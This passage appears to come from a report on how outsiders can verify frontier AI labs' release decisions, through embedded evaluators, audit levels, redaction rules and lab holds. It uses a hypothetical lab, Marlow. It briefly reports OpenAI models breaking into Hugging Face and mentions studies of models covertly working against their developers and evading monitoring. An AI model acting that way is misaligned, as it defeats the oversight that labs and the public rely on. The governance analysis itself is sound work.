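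The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR had not been given this much independence before. But it let companies leave the pilot secretly until they had approved the use of their non-public information. METR explained that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the rules and some of its judgments. For example, it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

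The silent exit is the worst of these terms. A lab that expects a bad result can leave, and outsiders can't tell it from a lab that never took part. Anthropic accepted a better arrangement for the review of automated research. It could veto publication, but METR could say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. Anthropic didn't use its veto or make any redactions. A lab that wants credit for inviting an attester should announce the attester's name, the subject and the expected date at the start.

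### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a lab when it makes a decision doesn't have to reconstruct the decision months later. In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments, but warned that they might not achieve much if the evaluators' findings had little influence on real decisions.

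OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the details of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the terms from the evaluators' side.

| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
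| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | No published length | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
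| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No published length | Internal workings of models |

None of the four has the job of examining a release decision. OpenAI chose to focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says its role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce may come closest to the release process because it can read safety case documents. If those include a dissent report and the training team's reply, Transluce could check whether the reply changed anything.

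Conversations with employees are the most promising part of these pilots for judging deliberation, because employees may remember whether a decision was still open. But Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has good reasons for this rule. An employee may misremember, or may talk confidently about another team's work. A formal attestation also commits the company to a claim that somebody could later prove false. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence it would least like people to see. If an employee tells Apollo that the launch date was fixed before the tests finished, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Unless Apollo finds an email that proves it, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined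 to confirm something. The evaluators could make these refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations they asked for, on which subjects, and how many OpenAI gave.

Critics argue that the evaluators don't have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. An employee who fears the company is unlikely to come forward on those terms, especially so soon after OpenAI fired three safety staff.

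OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and one of its managers described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt that no law required, but the access isn't what Altman promised. Transluce, which had reason to be polite about its host, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

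In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported on 5 December that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The two sides could settle much of the argument by publishing the scope they agreed on.

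The dispute does show the value of Apollo's right, under the agreement, to talk publicly about its limits. Transluce negotiated a similar right and will report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. It can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will receive its complete findings. The public will see less, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be a serious problem for anyone studying decisions to withhold a model.

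### Levels of assurance

Outsiders need a way to compare these arrangements, since labs may describe both a two-day visit and a four-month investigation as "independent review". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole company. Level 1 matches the best practice when the proposal came out in January 2026. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader view of the company's risks. At level 4, auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal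 for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

METR's 2025 review seems to fit level 1, since it was among the best work of its time and relied on many answers that METR couldn't verify. For example, METR couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into its models. The OpenAI pilots are harder to place. The evaluators see more internal material than most of their predecessors, which suggests level 2, but each studies only a small part of the company.

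To judge a release decision, an outsider needs an audit close to level 2. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions, using governance records and staff interviews, which would reveal a launch date fixed in advance. A level 2 audit could still miss a well-staged process. Ruling that out completely would require level 4, so for now outsiders can only show that staging is unlikely.

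Under the proposal, auditors should also list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. This rule would suit release decisions well. An attestation about Tern should lapse if Marlow changes the filter or opens access to more customers, because either change would be a new decision that nobody had checked.

Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain influence if labs needed more audits, so some caution about the proposal is sensible. It may still be right, but labs and the public should have a say in what the levels require.

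### Who pays the auditor

Auditors may go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. The best evidence of how much this matters is a randomised trial on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the trial in 2013. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

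Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors were more truthful at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. Plants in the new system responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

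These figures give a rough idea of how little a captured attestation is worth. Take 100 plants under the old system and assume that every plant within the limit received a clean report. Auditors then cleared all 41 plants that complied and 52 of the 59 that did not, or 88%. The likelihood ratio of a clean report was

1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1

An observer who started at even odds should have been only 53% confident that a plant with a clean report complied. If the new system cut the 88% by four-fifths, to about 18%, the ratio would rise to 5.7 and the observer's confidence would rise to 85%.

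The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment, random assignment or repeated measurements. Attesting to deliberation is also harder than measuring smoke, because no instrument can measure whether people in a meeting really deliberated. But a second attester could repeat some of the first one's interviews and compare the findings. An attester who expected this would have good reason to be careful.

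AI labs can probably influence their evaluators more through access than through money, because a lab that dislikes a review can choose not to invite the reviewers back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides a workspace. METR reports that companies have given it free access to models. METR's worry about preserving its relationships suggests that evaluators feel pressure to keep their access even when nobody pays them.

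A regulator could reduce the pressure by copying the trial. It could choose the attester for each release from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all labs contribute to, and guarantee the access they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, and standard terms that stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor. There are too few qualified organisations to make random assignment easy for now, but a lab could at least let somebody other than its management choose the attester.

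Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thinks it should next time. METR later reviewed one section of the report as part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a second opinion on Anthropic's assessment. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the public version put the speed-up in research at less than a factor of two,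 while in the private version Anthropic conceded that it could plausibly be more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the wider study, though the company let METR say so.

METR published all this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the August report covers. If the Trust wants an outside opinion to influence a release, it will have to ask for one while the lab can still change its plans.

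## Publishing the evidence without leaking hazardous details

METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research because it read evidence that the public can't see. Labs have to keep some evidence private, since a criminal might learn how to break into a company's network from a full test report on a model like Tern. But a lab can usually publish much more about how it made a decision than about what it found in its tests.

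### Who should see what

A lab can sort its release file into three levels of access. Here is how Marlow might do it.

| Level | What belongs there | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Dates, roles, release criteria, number and severity of findings, objections in general terms | They show how Marlow decided and don't help an attacker |
| Cleared reviewers only | Full test report, unfixed weaknesses in the filter, objections with names, emails with customers | Reviewers need them to check the public version, but a leak could hurt people or the company |
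| Nobody takes a copy | Tern's weights, working attack code, requests that still get past the filter | One leaked copy could do damage that nobody can undo |

Reviewers can check material on the last level without taking it away. To confirm that the filter blocked 41 of 60 requests, a reviewer can sit at Marlow's computer, watch the requests run again and write down only the count. If Marlow has published a hash commitment covering the requests, the reviewer can also confirm that these are the requests from 12 May.

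Even counts can help attackers. They learn little from knowing that 19 of 60 requests got past the filter, but a table of failures by request type would show them where to start. Marlow can publish the total and the severity ratings, and show the breakdown only to reviewers.

### Redacting Marlow's decision record

Marlow's decision record contains very little that is dangerous. In the public version, Marlow marks each cut where it occurs and gives the reason.

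| Line | What Marlow publishes | What Marlow cuts, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | Offer Tern only to vetted security firms. 13 May, 16:20. Public launch had been planned for 20 May. | Nothing |
| Criteria | The whole line, including 9 of 40 networks and 212 of 240 requests | Nothing |
| Promises already made | Sales told two customers to expect public access on 20 May. | Nothing; the record doesn't name the customers |
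| Options | All three | Nothing |
| Evidence read | The whole line, including that the head of product read only the summary | Nothing, although Marlow would like to |
| Objections | (Name cut: privacy) objected that the filter test was too narrow (details cut: misuse). Staff tried 60 more requests on 12 May, and the filter blocked 41. The objector still prefers a delay. | Osei's name, because Osei asked for this. The mention of languages, because Marlow uses the same filter on models that are already public. |
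| Reasons | The whole line | Nothing |
| Conditions | Reconsider public release when the filter blocks 95% in every (word cut: misuse) tested. End all access if anyone outside the vetted firms obtains it. | The word "language", because it would give away the cut above |
| Deciders | A. Brandt, CEO; L. Okafor, head of security | Nothing; people this senior should answer for the decision by name |
| Attached test report | Title, date, version and length | The 31 pages, which show how Tern broke into networks (misuse), how Marlow's test systems work (security) and how Marlow trained Tern (trade secrets) |

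The cut under "Conditions" would be easy to miss. If Marlow removed the mention of languages only from the objection, readers could still work out what the objection had been. Whoever redacts a record has to check everything else the lab publishes, including the system card, for each hidden fact.

Marlow cuts only a few words of the objection. A lazier lab would cut all of it and write "public safety" beside the gap, which would give no more protection and would hide some of the best evidence of deliberation in the record. Marlow can restore the words about languages once the filter has passed its tests in all of those languages.

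### When safety covers for embarrassment

Labs withhold information for five main reasons. The first is misuse risk, because somebody could use a detail to cause harm. The second is to protect the lab's own defences, for example by not revealing what its monitors fail to notice. The third is to keep trade secrets from competitors, and the fourth is to protect the privacy of staff and customers. The fifth is to avoid embarrassment, which protects only the lab's reputation and should never justify withholding anything.

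Misuse risk is the best excuse a lab has for withholding embarrassing information, because outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the detail, and anyone who demands to see it looks irresponsible. Hazardous and embarrassing information can also appear in the same sentence. Suppose a lab's record includes a sentence saying that a filter failed on requests in other languages and that the CEO chose not to wait for a fix. The lab could delete the whole sentence and truthfully say that it contained hazardous information, even though the part about the CEO wasn't hazardous.

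Governments have faced the same suspicion. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused on grounds of national security, and in 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, though no judge had read the report. The daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not made changes to the aircraft meant to prevent engine fires.

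The Air Force may not have been lying. A federal appeals court ruled against the families in 2005 when they tried to reopen the case, reasoning that details of the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time. But a judge who had read the report in 1953 could have considered releasing the part about maintenance separately.

A reviewer can check each of a lab's cuts by asking who could do what with the removed words that they can't do now. A proper answer is specific, such as "Attackers could get past the filter by writing in another language." A lab could write "Disclosure could undermine public safety" about anything, so that answer doesn't justify a cut.

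### METR's four tests

METR has asked questions like this about Anthropic's two sabotage reports, after reading them with and without the redactions. It applied four tests:

- **Scope:** what kind of information did the lab cut, and how much?
- **Justification:** are the reasons the lab gave in public the right ones?
- **Balance:** do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the lab's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
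- **Materiality:** do any of the cuts bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

| Test | 2025 report, on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2026 report, on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fairly small cuts about data filtering, training, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | METR accepted both reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity | Four labelled intellectual property and one public safety; METR questioned two labels |
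| Balance | Reasonable | Disclosure would cost Anthropic something and add little, but part of one passage could be public |
| Materiality | Only the cuts about computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment | The hidden information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic marked where it made each cut in the 2025 report. METR thought it valuable both to mark the cuts and to confirm publicly that Anthropic had marked them all, because readers then have some assurance that the rest of the text is intact. Without marks, readers can't tell whether a sentence has been removed from a paragraph that reads smoothly.

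The important details Anthropic withheld in 2025 were how much more effective computing power it had used to train Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them but recommended a summary. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase and some details of the differences. That is a good compromise, but METR relied partly on information the public still doesn't have when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low.

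The disagreements over the Opus 4.6 report were about labels. METR found that one passage marked "intellectual property protection" contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that "public safety" should have read "public safety and operational security". The errors were small, and METR didn't think Anthropic was hiding anything important. Still, two of the five labels were imprecise even though Anthropic knew METR would check the report, so outsiders should trust the labels less in a report that nobody has checked.

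METR's tests also didn't cover Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions METR had asked about the Opus 4.6 report. METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the public report, though some were informative. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs of rewarding the model for seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff then checked the unscanned tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also told METR about flaws in its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed.

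The public knows these things only because METR included them in its review. A lab can hide something by leaving it out of the document altogether, so that there is no redaction to mark. Reviewers should therefore compare the public version with both the unredacted document and the lab's whole file.

Whether a cut matters also depends on the question being asked. METR removed some material from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before publishing it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, told a reader on the forum LessWrong that the cuts were details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions, which were about the model.

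OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Anyone asking whether it deliberated would want to know what METR had told it six days earlier and whether anyone at OpenAI responded. Information that hardly matters for judging risk can matter a great deal for judging process, so someone reviewing a release decision should use the materiality test to check whether information bears on the four conditions of deliberation.

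### The right to say what is missing

An evaluator who can't publish all the evidence may still be able to tell readers that some is missing. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its pilot with OpenAI. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

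The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is a good rule, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce. Almost everything inside a lab is confidential, so OpenAI can nearly always give confidentiality as its reason for a cut. Apollo would be better protected if it asked OpenAI to explain what harm would come from publishing each finding it wants cut, and then published the number of times OpenAI couldn't.

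Transluce controls the text of its own report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include most of what Transluce learns. Transluce is allowed to say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with a cut, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives or the board's committee.

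It isn't clear who makes the final decision on cuts. Both evaluators describe OpenAI as requesting them, while OpenAI told NPR that assessors can publish after it redacts confidential information. The evaluators could clear this up by reporting which cuts they disputed and how each dispute was resolved.

In one sentence at the top of its Frontier Risk Report on four companies, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Any reader can understand this statement, and METR's reputation would suffer if it turned out to be false.

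METR mentioned only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it concedes that this was a subjective call. Companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the report, so readers can't tell how many cuts were made. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions.

For a release decision, the statement should include numbers. Marlow's reviewer might report that Marlow cut 14 passages from the file and restored two of the three that the reviewer disputed. The reviewer would then explain that the third concerned a customer's contract, and that without it readers can't check whether Marlow would have paid a penalty for delaying. The count should also include cuts by evaluators, who sometimes remove sensitive material themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*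 says that Apollo does this.

An evaluator that uses this right may suffer for it. After Apollo's head of research complained publicly about the scope of the pilot, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during ongoing talks, according to Faisal. Chen's objection may have been fair if OpenAI really was still negotiating. Even so, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back will notice the reaction. It would be safer to require a statement of limits in every report, so that publishing one doesn't look like an attack.

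### What the law lets labs withhold

California's *SB 53* (2025) lets labs redact the documents it makes them publish, but only when necessary to protect trade secrets, the lab's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A lab can't redact something just because it is embarrassing. The lab must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. A lab could argue that even describing a redaction would be dangerous, and outsiders would struggle to show otherwise.

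These rules don't cover decision records, so a lab can withhold an entire record without giving a reason. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted documents that labs have to keep, but the law doesn't require an outsider to compare them with the public versions.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who specifically need the information. The summaries could help the state understand why a lab kept a model inside the company, although the law doesn't require the lab to explain how it weighed the risks.

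*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence about their practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Redactions make government verification more important because the public can't verify the claims itself.

The EU's code of practice distinguishes more clearly between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. A lab that signs it gives the AI Office its Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The lab can remove anything from its published summary that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore read the lab's account of how it decided to proceed, but it must protect trade secrets, so its officials may be unable to tell the public what they found.

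### Letting reviewers in safely

Labs sometimes refuse access because a reviewer might leak the material or get hacked. Two proposals from 2026 address this worry. They are mostly about outsiders who test models, but much of their advice also applies to someone reading a release file.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests, and they learn little about how the lab built or tested it. At the middle level, they also get a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about the model. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model and get comprehensive information about it. The paper suggests the highest level for cases such as models whose release depends on the results of the evaluation.

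The EU's code asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, and the three levels are an attempt to define it. Reviewers also need enough time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a reviewer given four days to read a thousand pages of minutes and emails would probably miss things too.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including reading rooms on company premises, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of which files each visitor opened. The logs can also show whether a reviewer opened the file before signing. In QinetiQ's case, an empty log would have been evidence that it signed without doing so.

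The same log can also expose a source. If a reviewer suddenly opens five of Osei's emails, Marlow may guess that Osei has been talking. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and labs need privacy from each other, and explores cryptography and special hardware as solutions. Simpler measures may be enough for documents. The lab could send the log to a board committee that withholds it from management until the review is over, and the reviewer could keep interview notes on their own computer.

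Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rate how serious each danger is for six kinds of access, from sending requests to using the lab's computing systems, and match the dangers with technical, procedural and contractual protections.

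A reviewer can use this breakdown to argue with a lab that refuses access. Reading minutes, emails and an objection doesn't require access to the model, so the lab can't reasonably refuse on the grounds that the model might be stolen. It may still worry about accidental exposure or a stolen password, but a reading room and a temporary account should address most of those risks. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier labs, and Google supported the project, so it would be odd for Google to dismiss these protections as unrealistic.

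### What the public loses

If only a reviewer can read the full file, everybody else has to trust the reviewer. Even a small doubt about that person is costly. Take the attester from earlier who could confirm Marlow's claims for 60% of labs that deliberated and 8% of labs that didn't. If readers trust the attester completely, a signature raises their confidence from 50% to 88%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the attester is careless or captured and would sign anything. The likelihood ratio falls to

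(0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2) ≈ 2.6

and readers should be only 72% confident.

A second reviewer recovers most of the loss. If each has an independent 20% chance of signing anything, and honest reviewers who read the same file always agree, two signatures bring readers back to 84%. The benefit disappears if both reviewers share a weakness, such as a fear of losing access to the lab. It would be better to choose people with different employers and skills. An expert in testing AI models may miss a penalty clause that a commercial lawyer would spot at once.

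When only a small group of reviewers sees the evidence, the public also loses the chance that a stranger will notice a problem. Former employees, customers and rival researchers might read a public document, and they can know things the reviewers don't. Anthropic put the five worrying answers from its staff survey on Opus 4.6 into the system card, so anyone could ask what the company had done about them.

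Labs can let outsiders check more of the record later by giving redactions an end date. A weakness in a filter stops being hazardous soon after engineers fix it, and most trade secrets about training lose their value within a few years. Once the lab restores the missing words, everyone can check whether the reviewer was right to approve the cut. If a reviewer has approved many cuts and the lab reveals 40 of them at random, none of which hid something merely embarrassing, readers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 8% of that reviewer's approved cuts did. Someone outside the lab has to choose the 40, or the lab will reveal the ones that don't embarrass it. Objectors' names should stay private even after the redactions end, unless the objectors agree to publication.

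## Comparing the records with what the lab did

Even an unredacted release file contains only what the lab chose to write down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from the company's model cards and risk reports (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Outsiders can get around this by comparing the records with what the lab did.

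A lab's actions are harder to fake than its records when they require the lab to give up something it wanted. A lab that has already fixed its launch date stages its meetings so that it can launch on time. It will readily write another memo, but delaying the model would defeat that purpose. A hold, meaning a decision to delay, restrict or withhold a model, is therefore fairly good evidence that the lab hadn't settled the outcome in advance, unless it gained something else from the hold.

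### What outsiders can observe

| What the lab did | Where to look | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed a launch | Dates promised to customers | A finding or an objection changed the plan | Too few chips; an unfinished product |
| Restricted who gets the model | Sign-up pages, terms of use, customers | The lab took a particular danger seriously | Publicity; higher prices from a few buyers |
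| Changed the safeguards | Old requests, tried again on the new version | Test results led to engineering work | Complaints after release |
| Fixed the launch date before testing ended | Event bookings, contracts, staff accounts | The outcome was already closed | A provisional date that the lab was ready to move |
| Published documents late | Archived copies of the lab's website | Nobody finished the analysis before release | Finished tests and slow editing |

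The fourth row is the most damaging for a lab. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and had compressed safety testing into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. A party invitation is useful evidence because it isn't written for auditors. But companies have to book venues early, so an outsider should also ask whether the lab has ever moved a launch after booking the venue.

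According to its record of 13 May, Marlow will restrict Tern to vetted security firms until the filter blocks 95% of attack requests in every language tested. An outsider can test this by trying to sign up as an ordinary customer on 20 May, the original launch date. If Marlow opens Tern to the public in June, the outsider can ask for the new filter results. A score of 90% in any of those languages would mean that Marlow had ignored its own condition.

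### A lab that never holds a model back

Suppose a lab has released twelve models and never held one back. It may be approving everything automatically, or none of the twelve may have been dangerous enough to hold.

Let *p* be the chance that the lab holds back any given model, and assume that the releases are independent. The chance of twelve releases without a hold is (1 − *p*)^12. To find the highest hold rate that is still consistent with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

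(1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The lab's true hold rate could therefore be anything from zero to 22%. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, outsiders would need to see 59 releases without a hold, which would take almost five years at one a month.

How much an observer can learn about deliberation from the twelve releases depends on how often they expect a lab that deliberates to hold a model back. This table assumes that a lab that doesn't deliberate never holds one back, and that the observer starts with a 50% belief that the lab deliberates.

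| Hold rate of a lab that deliberates | Chance of twelve releases without a hold | Confidence that this lab deliberated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 44% |
| 5% | 54% | 35% |
| 10% | 28% | 22% |
| 22% | 5% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row is right, so a run of releases without a stop is weak evidence either way. The lab's own forecasts would help outsiders choose a row, because a lab that repeatedly predicted a 20% chance of a stop belongs near the bottom of the table. Outsiders also learn much less from twelve small updates to a model that is already public than from twelve large jumps in ability.

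Outsiders also miss some holds. They learned of two at OpenAI only from Zico Kolter's testimony. If they hear of only half of a lab's holds, twelve releases without a known hold are consistent with a true hold rate of up to 44%.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It gave access only to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and that Anthropic withheld it from the public largely because of these skills.

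Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision to hold the model back from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This suggests that people at Anthropic thought about the model instead of just applying a checklist. But because no published criterion required the hold, outsiders can't tell which test result would have led to a general release. The card's overview of the decision says staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. The overview doesn't give the date of the release decision, name the people who made it, or say whether Anthropic had ever planned a general release. If Anthropic never planned one, the tests may not have changed anything.

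A lab might also warn about a model for publicity. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and notes that the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, just two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public.

Those guardrails are better evidence than the two months. In June, Anthropic released a new model to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to everyone as Fable 5, which has blocks on high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers most of the blocked requests instead. If Anthropic had invented the danger for publicity, it could have got that publicity in April and sold the unrestricted model in June. Instead, it sold a product that frustrates some paying customers, and any customer can check that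 the blocks exist. The blocks might prolong the publicity, but they probably also cost Anthropic some sales.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of labs that deliberate would hold back a model like Mythos Preview, and that 8% of labs that don't deliberate would also hold it back, for publicity or some other reason. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so seeing the hold raises an observer's confidence that the lab deliberated from 50% to 71%. Now suppose that, among labs that held the model back, 80% of those that deliberated would add safeguards against the stated danger before a wider release, but only 30% of the others would. This second ratio is about 2.7, so how a hold ends can be as informative as the hold itself. If the observer sees both the hold and the safeguards, the combined ratio is 6.7 and their confidence should rise to 87%.

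*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, concludes that Anthropic probably broke the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a model changed its risk analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable one. Anthropic published the discussion for Mythos on 7 April, but announced the same day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy didn't define public deployment, however, so the partners' use may not have counted.

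A second rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish such a discussion after determining that a model in internal use posed significant extra risks. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days by 7 April. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic made that determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it, so the post leaves open whether Anthropic broke this rule. Anthropic may well have finished its analysis before giving partners access. Still, one person using public documents found a probable breach and a loophole, and anyone judging a release can make the same kind of check.

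### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. He described three recent holds, which are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
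- It limited staff use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
- It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage on the first two holds, but wrongly applies the six weeks to the model's release instead of to pretraining. Amodei gave a condition for ending the release pause, but no date.

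It is hard to say how much Anthropic lost by any of this. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the setback. Neither figure measures what Anthropic lost by postponing product launches, which matters most for judging the release pause.

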